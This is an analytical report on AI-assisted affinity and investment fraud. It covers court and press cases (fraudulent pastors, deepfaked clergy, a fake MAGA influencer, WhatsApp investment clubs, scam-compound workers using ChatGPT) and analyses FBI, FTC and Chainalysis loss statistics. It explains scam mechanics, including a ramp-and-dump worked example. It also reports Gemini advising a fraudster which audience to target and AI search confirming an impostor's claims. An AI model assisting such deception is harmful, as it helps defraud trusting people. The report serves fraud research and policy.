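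Police raids push in the same direction. Jacob Sims, a visiting fellow at Harvard University's Asia Center, told Marketplace that Cambodian operations can move to smaller sites because few of the gangs or their protectors have faced consequences. Gressel and colleagues expect this pressure to eventually make automation the only way to run such scams on a large scale. If they are right, the first fully automated romance-investment scams will probably come from small sites that no charity, reporter or satellite analyst is watching.

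## Documented cases in religious, political and investor communities

The evidence from scam compounds is mostly about workers who court strangers of every kind. None of the eleven cases below meets all three criteria for showing that someone used AI to defraud a particular community, though a few come close. The criteria are that the fraud drew on the trust between members of the community, that a court, a regulator or a company's own records documented the use of AI, and that the fraudsters fitted their content to the group.

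### Pastors with real followers

Eli Regalado led Victorious Grace, an online-only church in Denver, and sold a cryptocurrency called INDXcoin with his wife Kaitlyn. According to The Denver Gazette's *Denver grand jury indicts pastor, wife in $3.4 million cryptocurrency scam* (2025), the couple raised nearly $3.4 million from around 300 investors between January 2022 and July 2023 for a coin that state regulators called "essentially worthless". To sell the coin, Regalado spoke of "sowing" and "tithing" and promised people in his church ten times their money, according to Fortune (2024).

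A grand jury indicted the couple on 40 felony charges in July 2025, and a civil court found them liable for fraud that September. Colorado's securities commissioner called them "21st century false prophets". The Block's *'The Lord told us to'* lists a Range Rover, jewellery, yachting trips and dental work among the purchases made with the money.

Regalado was a pastor himself, so he didn't need a model to imitate one, and he started selling almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two newer cases also involve pastors, and neither scheme depended on AI. In one, a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, convicted Richard Reinaldo Garcia of conspiracy to commit wire fraud (Colliander, 2026, *Pastor lurade investerare på 55 miljoner*). Garcia had offered profits from church renovations and Christian concerts, and more than 70 investors lost over $6 million.

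In the other case, prosecutors have charged a Washington pastor who allegedly persuaded parishioners and others to put more than $13 million into a fake internet company. When people asked about their money, he told them they were possessed by demons, according to The Christian Post's *Pastor allegedly bilked $13M from parishioners then called them demon-possessed* (2026). In the 1990s, the Baptist Foundation's president similarly responded to awkward questions with his letter about "attacks from Satan".

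Impostors can also succeed without AI. Scammers emailed a woman in Grimes County, Texas, in her pastor's name and asked her to buy gift cards for church volunteers. She lost $23,000 (Graves, 2026, *Grimes County woman loses $23,000 after scammer impersonates her pastor via email*).

### Imitated clergy

Jennifer LeClaire leads a church in Davie, Florida, but most of her audience knows her only online, where she has nearly 600,000 YouTube followers and broadcasts morning prayers on Facebook. Scammers won the trust of a follower called Sergio with an AI-generated video in which LeClaire seemed to address him from her home, then asked him for money, according to the Miami Herald's *Scamming the faithful*. Sergio later messaged LeClaire to demand the phone call and prophetic counselling he thought she had promised him. She could not convince him that the video was fake, and she never learned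 how much he had paid.

The fake video was fuzzy, and the figure in it blinked too much and urged viewers to "get more better in Christ Jesus together". LeClaire thinks Sergio believed it partly because English is not his first language. In the Miami Herald's *The newest church scam*, she adds that he was desperate for help. The crude errors could have filtered out skeptical viewers, as Herley argues the absurd claims in Nigerian scam emails do, but the scammers may have just lacked better tools. LeClaire warned her followers about the video in March 2025, and current models rarely make such crude mistakes.

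The video let the scammers exploit LeClaire's standing in a way that fluent text alone could not. It worked because Sergio knew her only through videos. Someone who attended her church every week could have asked her in person.

Father Rafael Capó, a Miami priest who mixes faith with bodybuilding and has over 112,000 Instagram followers, has found hundreds of fake profiles of himself in recent years. Scammers used AI to create a false profile and asked his followers to donate to an invented ministry. Both young and old people wrote to ask him which account was real. He told the Miami Herald that the problem eased after the platforms began verifying his profile.

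Faith leaders in Alabama, Florida, Missouri, Nebraska, New York and the Philippines have warned their followers about AI imitations of clergy, according to Security Management's *Troublesome Tithes*. Churchgoers find the fakes hard to recognise because many real pastors also ask for donations or sell things online. In November 2025, the podcaster Father Mike Schmitz warned about videos falsely attributed to him, some of which promised spiritual protection, according to the Catholic news site Zeale.

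These warnings show that the imitations exist, but they include little about losses. In the accounts above, Sergio is the only identified person who paid, and nobody knows the amount. Some of the fakes did not ask for money. For example, one widely shared clip showed Pope Leo XIV praising Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, which is propaganda and not fraud. The evidence that AI made these videos comes from the people they imitate and from reporters. It is believable, but no court or regulator has tested it.

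### A partisan persona

In January 2026 a 22-year-old medical student in northern India, whom the magazine Wired called Sam, began posting on Instagram as Emily Hart, a blonde American nurse. His AI-generated pictures showed her drinking beer, ice fishing and shooting, with captions against abortion and illegal immigration. The account gained more than 10,000 followers within a month. Sam said he earned thousands of dollars from Trump-themed T-shirts and from subscriptions to a site where he sold explicit images of her. ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026) retells Wired's findings.

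Sam chose his audience on advice from Google's Gemini, which he consulted after posting generic pictures of attractive women without much success. According to the transcript he gave Wired, Gemini suggested a conservative niche and described older conservative men as loyal and relatively well off. Google did not dispute the exchange. Its spokesperson told The Independent that Sam had asked how to reach an audience with particular political beliefs and that Gemini had "responded accordingly" (*Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer*, 2026).

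F, the effort of learning to pass as a member, must have been close to zero for Sam. He was an outsider by nationality, age and sex, yet he spent only 30 to 50 minutes a day on the whole operation. His is the clearest case on public record of how easily a model can supply a community's tastes and vocabulary.

It is much less clear that Sam defrauded anyone. His customers received the pictures and T-shirts they paid for, and Wired found that few of the fans cared whether Emily was real. Instagram removed the account in February for "fraudulent" activity, but Sam says he wasn't scamming people. The OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026) lists the case as an incident that caused financial and social harm, but an AI system wrote that summary and it names no victim. Sam did not use Emily to recommend a worthless coin to her subscribers, which would have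 been a textbook affinity fraud.

He had also tried a liberal version, which failed. He told Wired that Democrats recognise AI images and that Trump supporters are "dumb", and the second remark made headlines. His experience with two personas is too little evidence to compare how gullible the two political movements are. He may have put less work into the liberal account, and bikini pictures probably appeal to older men whatever their politics. He also said that hostile comments from liberals brought the conservative Emily more viewers. A liberal persona would have needed equally hostile opponents to benefit in the same way.

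### Investment clubs on WhatsApp

The best-documented case among investors was filed in court on 22 December 2025. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) alleges that four investment clubs and three crypto trading platforms worked together to take at least $14 million from Americans between January 2024 and January 2025. These remain allegations, but the complaint describes every stage of an investment-club scam.

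Social media advertisements, some featuring deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals, led people to WhatsApp groups. In each group, a "professor" sent out commentary on shares and the economy, and an "assistant" dealt with members day to day. Both passed on trading tips that supposedly came from AI. Members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the tips. The SEC alleges that the scheme's own people wrote at least some of these posts.

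The professor then sent members to one of the platforms. It displayed live crypto prices and a balance matching each person's deposits, but no trading took place. One professor said he trusted his platform because of its licences, but it had none from the SEC or the futures industry's regulator, and its basic registrations were not evidence that it was honest.

Next, the clubs offered new tokens in companies that did not exist. One supposedly made brain-computer interfaces and another robots that ran on a blockchain. An investor who bought the first company's tokens at $2 saw the price on his screen pass $16. Another, who put $1 million into a satellite venture, believed he had about $28 million. The platforms also offered loans so that members could buy more. These loans were fictitious too, but they gave the platforms a pretext to demand more money. Members who tried to withdraw had to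 repay their loans first, with money from outside the account.

At this point the clubs appealed to members' loyalty. One professor called repaying the loans "a battle to protect the reputation and value of the Wealth Club itself!" An assistant in another club said the club had guaranteed the loans and would go bankrupt if members didn't pay. Members who paid still received nothing. The platforms then announced that the SEC was investigating them and offered faster withdrawals for another fee.

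The Baptist Foundation drew on a fellowship that had existed for generations. These clubs created their own fellowship in a few months, and some victims were apparently willing to pay to save it. The case therefore counts as using a community's trust, even though the community was partly staged. However, the professors promised large profits in new technology to anyone who answered an advertisement, and the content was not tailored to any existing group.

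The fraudsters used the promise of AI mainly to attract investors. Two of the clubs had "AI" in their names, and the SEC alleges that the software supposedly behind the tips never existed. Only one sentence of the 29-page complaint describes the fraudsters actually using AI, and it concerns deepfakes in the advertisements. Models may also have written the professors' messages, but nobody has established this.

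The SEC has traced the losses to 57 people who paid in crypto and 26 who paid in ordinary money. Depending on how many people are in both groups, the average victim lost between about $170,000 and $250,000. Two victims, one who wired more than $1 million abroad and another who wired more than $1.4 million, account for at least a sixth of the total. This fits the earlier suggestion that a gang with limited means of moving money does best by concentrating on its richest victims.

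### How a pump works

Other clubs steer their members to real shares on real exchanges. The FBI alert *Fraudsters Target US Stock Investors through Investment Clubs Accessed on Social Media* (July 2025) calls this scheme a "ramp-and-dump", a pump and dump that lasts several weeks or months, with the club's members as the buyers. Some of the supposed members may be bots or fake accounts.

In a hypothetical example, a gang quietly buys a million shares in an obscure company at 50 cents each, about what they are worth. The club's expert then tells the first 50 members to buy, and each spends $4,000 on 2,000 shares, paying ordinary shareholders an average of $2 a share. Few shares are for sale, so these purchases push the price up to $5. The first members are now up 150 percent and tell everyone. Another 200 people join and spend $25,000 each, and the gang sells them its million shares at $5.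 Then the buying stops and the price falls back to 50 cents.

| Who (all figures invented) | Gave up | Ended with | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gang | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | +$4,500,000 |
| Ordinary shareholders who sold | Shares worth $50,000 | $200,000 | +$150,000 |
| First 50 members | $200,000 | Shares worth $50,000 | −$150,000 |
| Next 200 members | $5,000,000 | Shares worth $500,000 | −$4,500,000 |

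The trading moves money around without creating any, so the gains and losses cancel out. For a while, any of the first members could have sold at $5 and made a real profit of $6,000. But a later member would then have bought those shares instead of the gang's, costing the gang $10,000. The expert therefore has to keep early members from selling while using their success to recruit others. A promise to cover losses helps, and the FBI lists such promises among the warning signs.

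A pump-and-dump scheme also avoids the laundering problem that limits other scams, because victims buy shares through their own brokers and the gang receives the money as proceeds from selling its shares. The gang still needs brokerage accounts that investigators can't connect to it, which probably explains why some fraudsters ask members for access to their accounts or offer to pay them to open new ones.

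The promoter of a crypto token can create the whole supply and so acquire a stake for almost nothing. The operators of the fake platforms in the SEC's case went further and made up a rising price.

Regulators elsewhere have seen the same pattern. In October 2025, New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority (FMA, 2025) warned of fake Facebook pages that drew people into WhatsApp groups, where suspected fraudsters pumped shares. The FMA said some of the shares traded on Nasdaq and some of the companies were based in China. The scam had previously involved only impersonating banks and businesses. In Australia, four people pleaded guilty in June 2025 to pushing up share prices and dumping the shares, according to *Pump and dump scammers put regulators on high alert* (2025), published by the securities regulator ASIC.

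FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, dates the surge in complaints about such groups to autumn 2023 (*Social Media ‘Investment Group’ Imposter Scams Continue to Rise*). That was less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. No official has gone further than the FBI, which says the fake members "may be bots", in attributing them to AI models.

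### Ranchers, soybean growers and estate agents

Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, spent four months in KK Park, the compound on the Thai border. His job was to persuade American estate agents to invest in fake crypto schemes. He found them through their advertisements on property websites and wrote to them posing as a wealthy investor, such as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean grower. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) reports that he used the free version of ChatGPT to pick up local expressions and to answer questions about crypto or a particular town's housing market, because "you need to feel familiar."

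Okindo tailored his messages to estate agents, a group with its own vocabulary and concerns, but he posed as a customer rather than a fellow agent. Agents have a commercial reason to be friendly to a rich stranger, which also makes them more likely than most people to reply.

This case is better called targeted fraud with group tailoring than affinity fraud. The worker passed for a rural American when he was really a captive in Myanmar, but if that counted as pretending to belong to a wider group, almost every scammer who hides his nationality would be committing affinity fraud, and the term would lose its use. He had the technical means to commit affinity fraud, since he could have used the same chatbot to pose as a fellow agent who had done well in crypto.

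The evidence comes almost entirely from Okindo. Reuters couldn't verify every detail, but a charity involved in his rescue confirmed that he was among the Kenyans freed, and about a dozen other forced workers gave similar accounts. OpenAI declined to discuss his case, so no company record supports his account.

He approached only dozens of agents a week, which seems too few when his bosses wanted two a day to deposit money. If he wrote to 50, about a quarter would have had to pay. Perhaps he counted only the agents who answered, or perhaps hardly anyone met the quota, which would fit his description of beatings and electric shocks for workers who fell short.

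### A footballer who didn't exist

In August 2026 the FBI arrested Daejon Love, 35, who had allegedly posed for years as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. Taylor Chan, 18, allegedly pretended to be his financial adviser. Prosecutors say Love courted women and the two men took about $1.3 million from more than two dozen of them (ESPN, *Man who posed as 49ers player faces federal fraud charges*, 2026). The women believed they were investing. A grand jury has since indicted Love on a wire fraud conspiracy charge (CBS News, *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted*, 2026).

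Love posed as an NFL player using training videos, team clothing and tagged posts, and he bought followers and views. An FBI agent added in an affidavit that search engines and AI occasionally described him as a real player, and that investigators also got such results in January 2026. *How AI search aided scam from phony NFL player, fake financial advisor* (Cohen, 2026) quotes online marketing specialists who explain that this can happen because AI search tools look for agreement between sources and combine them into one confident answer. Several pages that all go back to the same liar can therefore pass for confirmation.

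This matters for affinity fraud because people check recommendations. Cohen cites a survey in which 96 percent of affluent people who got a personal referral to a financial adviser still looked the adviser up online before making contact. A wary member of a congregation might do the same after a friend's recommendation. If the search tool repeats the fraudster's claims, it serves the same function as the songbird, the trusted member who vouches for the investment in good faith.

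How much it helped Love is unknown. His scheme began in 2022, before AI search was common, and the affidavit passage describes what investigators saw, not what the women saw. One Google search in the court documents also returned a link to the team's official list of players, where anyone could have looked for his name. The FBI describes something closer to a side effect of Love's fake profiles, although the headline of Prada (2026), *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI*, suggests that he operated the AI himself.

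### The cases side by side

| Case | Used a community's trust? | AI use officially documented? | Content fitted to the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INDXcoin | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Garcia's church renovations | Yes | None known | Yes |
| Washington pastor's internet company | Yes | None known | Unclear |
| Email from a false pastor, Texas | Yes | None known | Yes |
| LeClaire deepfake | Yes | No, press and pastor only | Yes |
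| Capó's fake profiles | Yes | No, press and priest only | Yes |
| Emily Hart | Yes, if it was a fraud | No, creator's transcript only | Yes |
| Clubs in the SEC complaint | Yes, in a manufactured group | Yes, for some advertisements | No |
| Ramp-and-dump clubs | Yes, in a manufactured group | No, only suspected bots | No |
| Okindo and the estate agents | No | No, worker's testimony | Yes |
| Daejon Love | No | Yes, but only in search results | No |

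Officials have documented AI in two of the eleven cases, and the fraudsters in those two did not tailor their content to an existing community. If careful newspaper reporting counted as documentation, the LeClaire and Capó cases would pass all three tests, and the Emily Hart case might. These cases are small as far as anyone knows, whereas the three real pastors, who did not need AI, account for more than $22 million.

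### Which frauds come to light

Large frauds are more likely to be documented than small ones because regulators and prosecutors can't pursue every fraud. Federal agencies seldom build a case around a single loss of about $20,000, which is roughly what a fraud on a community of a few hundred people might bring in. The woman in Grimes County lost about that much, and her story became public through a local television station.

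Clumsy frauds are also easier to notice. LeClaire's followers spotted the bad grammar, and Capó found out about his impostors because people asked him which profile was real. Someone who gives $50 to a convincing imitation of a priest will probably never learn it was fake, let alone report it.

Lawyers have little reason to prove that a fraudster used AI, because lying to investors is illegal whether a person or an AI wrote the lie. The SEC could therefore limit its discussion of deepfakes to one sentence without weakening its case. If officials recorded AI use in only one of every ten frauds that involved it, the chance that they would record it in none of six AI-assisted community frauds would be slightly more than half. The blank entries in the table are therefore weak evidence that AI was absent.

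Press reports probably overstate AI's share of these frauds, and court files understate it. Journalists favor cases involving AI because they make better stories. The Emily Hart case received international coverage despite no known customer complaints, while church gift-card scams mostly make local news.

The record is also out of date. Colorado's regulator acted against INDXcoin about two years after sales began, and the SEC sued the WhatsApp clubs almost two years after they opened. At that pace, a fraud started in autumn 2026 using the latest AI models would first appear in court papers in late 2028.

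## What complaint and enforcement figures show

Complaint figures come out within months and cover about a million reports a year, far more than the handful of frauds that court cases document years later. The FBI collects complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), a website where anyone can report an online crime. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first to count complaints that mention AI.

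FBI analysts assign each complaint to one of 26 crime types and adjust the claimed losses. They can also add a label such as "Cryptocurrency" or "AI Related". The AI label means only that the person mentioned artificial intelligence in the complaint. In 2025, 22,364 complaints had this label, or 2.2 percent of the total, and the people who filed them lost $893 million.

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Losses | Mean loss |
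|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud, all | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Investment fraud, AI-referenced | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |
| Romance fraud, all | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Romance fraud, AI-referenced | 626 | $19 million | $30,400 |

Complaints that mention AI account for 6.0 percent of investment complaints and 7.3 percent of the losses. For romance fraud, they account for 2.7 percent of complaints and 2.0 percent of losses. Neither gap is good evidence that AI makes investment scams more profitable or romance scams less so.

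### Why the AI label measures so little

Victims mention AI only when they notice or suspect it. They may realise later that a badly made video of a famous investor was a deepfake, but a victim who chatted for two months with a worker who pasted every message through ChatGPT would see no sign of it. The AI label therefore misses translation and drafting, the uses that compound workers described most often.

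AI-referenced complaints also include scams that used AI only as a selling point. A victim of the clubs in the SEC's complaint, which offered allegedly fictitious AI trading tips, would naturally mention AI even if people had typed every message. Such cases are probably common, because fake crypto platforms often advertise AI trading, and cryptocurrency accounted for 83 percent of the losses in AI-referenced complaints, compared with 54 percent of all losses.

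The 6 percent is therefore compatible with almost any level of AI use. In these invented cases, the same share of complaints mentions AI every time:

| Scams that use AI | Their victims who mention it | Other victims who mention a supposed AI product | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | All | None | 6% |
| 60% | 10% | None | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| None | – | 6% | 6% |

The FBI says the gap between AI-referenced losses of $632 million and total investment losses of more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because scams that used no AI would produce the same gap. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, although nobody confirmed it.

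A few very large losses can also largely determine a mean, as they probably did for counterfeiting and copyright complaints. Only 63 of those 2,386 complaints mentioned AI, but they account for 38 percent of the money lost. In the romance category, the whole gap is about $6 million, so it would almost disappear if a dozen of the 626 victims had each lost another $500,000.

The one-type rule affects the romance figures too. A romance-investment scam has to go under either romance or investment, and many of the costliest presumably go under investment. The romance category also includes calls in which a scammer clones the voice of a relative who supposedly needs money urgently. In its discussion of AI, the FBI puts losses to these "distress" scams at over $5 million. If all of those victims mentioned AI, such calls account for about a quarter of the $19 million. They usually involve smaller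 sums than a long courtship.

The FBI's breakdown of AI complaints by crime type is also incomplete. Each complaint has exactly one crime type, but the types in the table add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, leaving 8,868 complaints and $95 million unaccounted for. The FBI gives two different counts of complaints that mention both AI and crypto, 7,623 on one page and 8,712 on another.

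If the 1,089 extra crypto complaints were all investment fraud, the mean loss in AI-referenced investment complaints would fall from $145,100 to about $131,300. If all 8,868 missing complaints were investment fraud, it would fall to about $55,000, less than half the mean for investment fraud in general. Whether the AI-referenced mean is higher or lower than the general one depends on how the FBI's analysts classified the complaints that its table leaves out.

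### Affinity fraud has no category

Affinity fraud is not one of the 26 crime types. The definition of investment fraud mentions Ponzi and pyramid schemes, so an online version of the Baptist Foundation would be counted there, along with fake trading platforms that targeted strangers. "Charity" became a category in 2025, with 662 complaints and $7.9 million in losses, but it covers fake donations rather than investments sold through a church.

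The closest available figure for affinity fraud is the FBI's count of investment-club scams, about 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses. That is less than 2 percent of investment losses, which seems too low, because the FBI says in the same document that crypto investment scammers often introduce victims to groups of supposed industry insiders, and it puts losses to crypto investment fraud at $7.2 billion. The investment-club count probably includes only clubs that matched the FBI's July 2025 warning about manipulated shares.

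Utah had by far the most Ponzi schemes per person in Maglich's database, but it ranks only seventeenth among the states in IC3 losses per person, close to the national average. Either fraud within congregations is a small part of what Utahns lose, or much of it is never reported to IC3, an internet crime website, because it happens face to face and the victims keep quiet. IC3 data can't distinguish between these explanations.

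The category is missing partly because of the complaint form. In *Consumer Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, Bagdoyan (2026) explains that IC3 has no field where people can say what kind of scam they experienced. They describe it in their own words, and analysts classify the description. If a victim writes that "a man from our parish" sold her the tokens, the detail that identifies the scam as affinity fraud stays in the free text and does not appear in any table.

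### Why investment losses keep rising

Reported investment losses have nearly doubled in two years:

| Year | Complaints | Losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39,570 | $4.57 billion | $115,500 |
| 2024 | 47,919 | $6.57 billion | $137,100 |
| 2025 | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |

Losses to internet crime of all kinds grew faster before ChatGPT existed than they did as generative AI spread. They rose about 145 percent from 2020 to 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and 67 percent from 2023 to 2025. The pandemic moved much of life online and may have inflated the earlier growth, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of AI. But the fact that losses rose while generative AI spread is not enough to show one.

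Crypto explains some of the rise, but not all of the recent growth. It features in about 84 percent of investment losses, and it lets a gang in Myanmar receive a pensioner's savings in minutes. But the FBI's percentages imply that investment losses not involving crypto grew by roughly 80 percent in 2025, from a much smaller base, while crypto investment losses grew by 25 percent.

Investment complaints may also have risen because more people are reporting. They rose by 52 percent between 2024 and 2025, but complaints about identity theft rose by 48 percent, credit card and cheque fraud by 46 percent, and harassment and stalking by 85 percent. These crimes have little in common except that people report them on the same website. Phishing complaints, however, fell slightly.

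The FBI attributes most crypto investment scams to scam compounds. A gang that doubles its workforce sends twice as many messages, with or without AI. AI and extra workers would both raise the number of complaints, and these data do not separate their effects.

Under the earlier formula, cheaper conversations should bring in poorer victims and so lower the mean loss. The mean loss fell by 14 percent in 2025, but it had risen by 19 percent in 2024. It would also fall if more victims reported, because the new reports would come from people with small losses.

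### The Federal Trade Commission's figures

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, runs a second national database. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and lost $15.9 billion, about half of it to investment scams. Total fraud losses have risen nearly 430 percent since 2020, which the FTC attributes largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who lost $100,000 or more.

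The FTC's database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including the FBI, so its figures don't independently confirm the FBI's. Adding the two totals would count many victims twice. The FTC's figures cover only consumers, while the FBI's also include businesses.

The FTC puts the average loss to an investment scam at over $10,000, while the FBI's mean is $118,500. The FTC's figure is probably a median. If it were a mean of about $10,000, the $7.9 billion lost to investment scams would require nearly 800,000 reports, more than a quarter of all the fraud reports the FTC received. A median so far below the mean is consistent with most victims losing thousands of dollars and a few losing far more.

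The databases also point to different reasons for rising losses. In 2024 the FTC received about as many fraud reports as the year before, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent, and losses rose by a quarter. Scams may have become more convincing, which would fit an AI explanation, or people may have stopped reporting scams they had seen through. In 2025 the number of reports rose as well.

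### Estimating what nobody reports

Most fraud victims never complain to the authorities. The FTC and the GAO cite a study by the economist Keith Anderson, who found that 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, which is a private organisation. The Justice Department estimated in 2015 that 15 percent of fraud victims report to law enforcement.

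Dividing the reported sum by the share of victims who report gives an estimate of total losses. Each reported dollar represents about 21 dollars lost at Anderson's reporting rate, and fewer than seven at the Justice Department's. The weak step is the assumption that people who report have lost about as much as people who don't. Someone who loses $500,000 is probably much more likely to tell the authorities than someone who loses $40.

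The FTC estimates that fraud cost consumers up to $195.9 billion in 2024. Dividing the $12.8 billion that consumers reported that year by a 4.8 percent reporting rate would give $267 billion, so the agency apparently assumed that at least some losses are reported at a higher rate. For people aged 60 and over, FTC (2025) gives a range of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the assumptions about underreporting. The FTC warns that underreporting is not well understood, particularly when losses are high. The eightfold range reflects that uncertainty, and it is far too wide to show whether losses grew by a quarter in a given year.

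*The Scam Economy* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion or more. The group's update, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), gives $148.2 billion for 2025, and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud.

Both 2025 figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, as is the group's estimate for crypto, so the group seems to have used one multiplier throughout. This makes little sense for AI, because a multiplier for underreporting doesn't account for victims who fail to recognise AI, and no multiplier can correct for fake AI products. The group also says AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI's AI label overlaps with its crime types, so those losses are already in the total.

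Victims probably report affinity fraud less often than other fraud, since they try to settle matters within the group. If 15 percent of other fraud victims complained but only 5 percent of affinity fraud victims did, complaint counts would make affinity fraud look a third as common, relative to other fraud, as it is. Nobody has measured the actual reporting rate for affinity fraud.

### Australia

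Australia's government reported that scam losses fell 13.1 percent from 2022 to 2023. It credits its National Anti-Scam Centre, which brings police, banks and other companies together to share data and disrupt scams. According to Bagdoyan, the United States has no comparable national strategy. The FBI's total for internet crime losses rose 21 percent in the same period.

Scammers had the same language models available for both countries, so AI did not by itself determine the direction of the losses. The comparison shows little more than that. The fall in Australia's losses covers a single year, early in the spread of generative AI, and the government is not a neutral source on the success of its own agency. Gangs that find Australia harder to target may also move to other countries, which would shift some of the losses rather than prevent them.

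### Following the money on the blockchain

Payments in most cryptocurrencies leave a public record, so investigators can estimate what scammers receive without waiting for victims to complain. Chainalysis estimates the 2025 total at a record $17 billion, according to *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026).

Such totals are provisional because Chainalysis counts only addresses it has identified as criminal, and it keeps identifying more. It first estimated all illicit crypto transactions in 2023, which include much besides scams, at $24.2 billion. A year later, it raised that estimate to $46.1 billion in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

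The $17 billion estimate also appears too low compared with the FBI's figures. Reported losses in FBI complaints that mention crypto total $11.4 billion. If both figures were right and covered the same crimes, people who complained to one American agency would account for two-thirds of the world's crypto scam losses. Some of the $11.4 billion comes from crimes that Chainalysis may classify differently, and some victims may overstate their losses. Even so, the losses reported in the FBI's crypto investment complaints alone equal over 40 percent of the Chainalysis total.

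As mentioned earlier, Chainalysis also found that scam operations linked to AI vendors took in far more money than the rest. The linked operations are known scammers who bought AI tools through blockchain payments, according to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication. Chainalysis interprets the gap as a sign of "higher operational efficiency and potentially broader victim reach", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The Next Web goes further and describes the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them into victims. But Chainalysis compared different operations, and nobody observed the same gang before and after it bought the tools.

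The main problem with Chainalysis's comparison is how it sorts gangs. A gang that pays for ChatGPT with a credit card, or uses the free version as Okindo did, is counted as not using AI. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT, so the comparison may be between gangs that buy specialised tools on criminal markets and gangs that use ordinary ones. Larger gangs can better afford the specialised tools, and they also make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to find one to an AI vendor.

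If larger gangs are more likely to buy AI tools, buyers will take more on average even if the tools don't help them. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 gangs take $0.5 million each, the other ten take $5 million each, and AI tools add nothing to anyone's income. If 5 percent of the small gangs and half of the large ones buy AI tools with traceable crypto, the buyers will average about $2.9 million and the others about $750,000. Those averages are close to the $3.2 million and $719,000 that Chainalysis found.

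Chainalysis sells blockchain tracing to governments and companies, so it profits when customers believe that crypto crime is large, growing and sophisticated. It therefore benefits from alarming comparisons, and it chooses which ones to publish and how to describe them. This is no reason to think its numbers are false, and few others could produce them.

Chainalysis also found that the average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, according to Investment Executive. The earlier comparison suggested that AI-linked operations receive smaller transfers than others, so a rapid spread of AI tools in 2025 should have lowered the average. Some other change must have outweighed any such effect, perhaps a shift towards richer victims.

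### What enforcement counts record

Enforcement figures depend on agencies' budgets, priorities and legal powers as well as on how much fraud there is. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FTC brought 40 law enforcement actions involving fraudulent schemes, compared with 3 million reports of fraud in the 2025 calendar year. One of them, against IM Mastery Academy, concerned an alleged investment-training scam that took in over a billion dollars, but it counts as one action, just as a case against a small debt-relief firm would.

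In most FTC cases involving AI, the AI is the product being sold. The agency has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do or how much money customers could make with them, including a firm that misstated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. A count of "AI fraud" that included these cases would not show whether scammers were using models to imitate a community.

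Criminal charges don't identify affinity fraud either. Garcia, who took money for church renovations, and Love, the supposed footballer, were both charged with conspiracy to commit wire fraud. A database of Justice Department cases sorted by charge would group them together, and only the case files would show that Garcia had used a religious community.

The same fraud can also be counted more than once. The Regalados, for example, faced both a civil suit and a criminal indictment over INDXcoin, so adding up actions by the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), state regulators and prosecutors would overstate the number of separate frauds. On the other hand, the SEC's single complaint against four clubs and three platforms would count as one action.

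Scammers' distance from American regulators probably distorts the enforcement record most. The FTC told Congress that the threat of a civil suit won't always dissuade people who are willing to commit crimes, and that international cases are difficult and expensive. Some countries don't allow American officials to gather evidence there before filing a case. The agency therefore prioritizes cases against American companies that help foreign scammers, such as payment processors and telephone carriers.

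In 2025 the FBI and its Indian counterpart made about 175 arrests abroad in 13 joint operations, but these targeted call centres that pose as technical support or government offices. A pastor in Denver is much easier to prosecute than a team leader in a Myanmar scam compound. Because insiders like the pastor have little need of AI and the compounds use it daily, enforcement records will overrepresent affinity fraud without AI and underrepresent AI-assisted fraud.

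### What a useful statistic would count

IC3 could learn much more by adding a few questions to its complaint form. It could ask whether the victim and the person who recommended the investment belonged to the same group, what kind of group it was, and roughly how many members it had. Asking whether the victim had known anyone in the group offline before the investment came up would distinguish a real congregation from a WhatsApp club full of fake members. The date of first contact would also help, because a complaint filed in 2025 may concern a scam that began in 2023.

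The AI label should be split into three labels, for scams that advertised an AI product, scams in which the victim suspected AI, and scams in which investigators found evidence of it, for example in seized devices or a model provider's records. Only the last would come close to measuring how often scammers use AI, and it would include few cases at first.

Investigators could fill the gap by drawing a random sample of 500 investment complaints and asking messaging platforms and AI companies to match the accounts involved. If they could match every case, their estimate of the share of these scams that use AI would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. In practice, they could match only some cases, and they would miss AI use by gangs that ran their own open-weight models.

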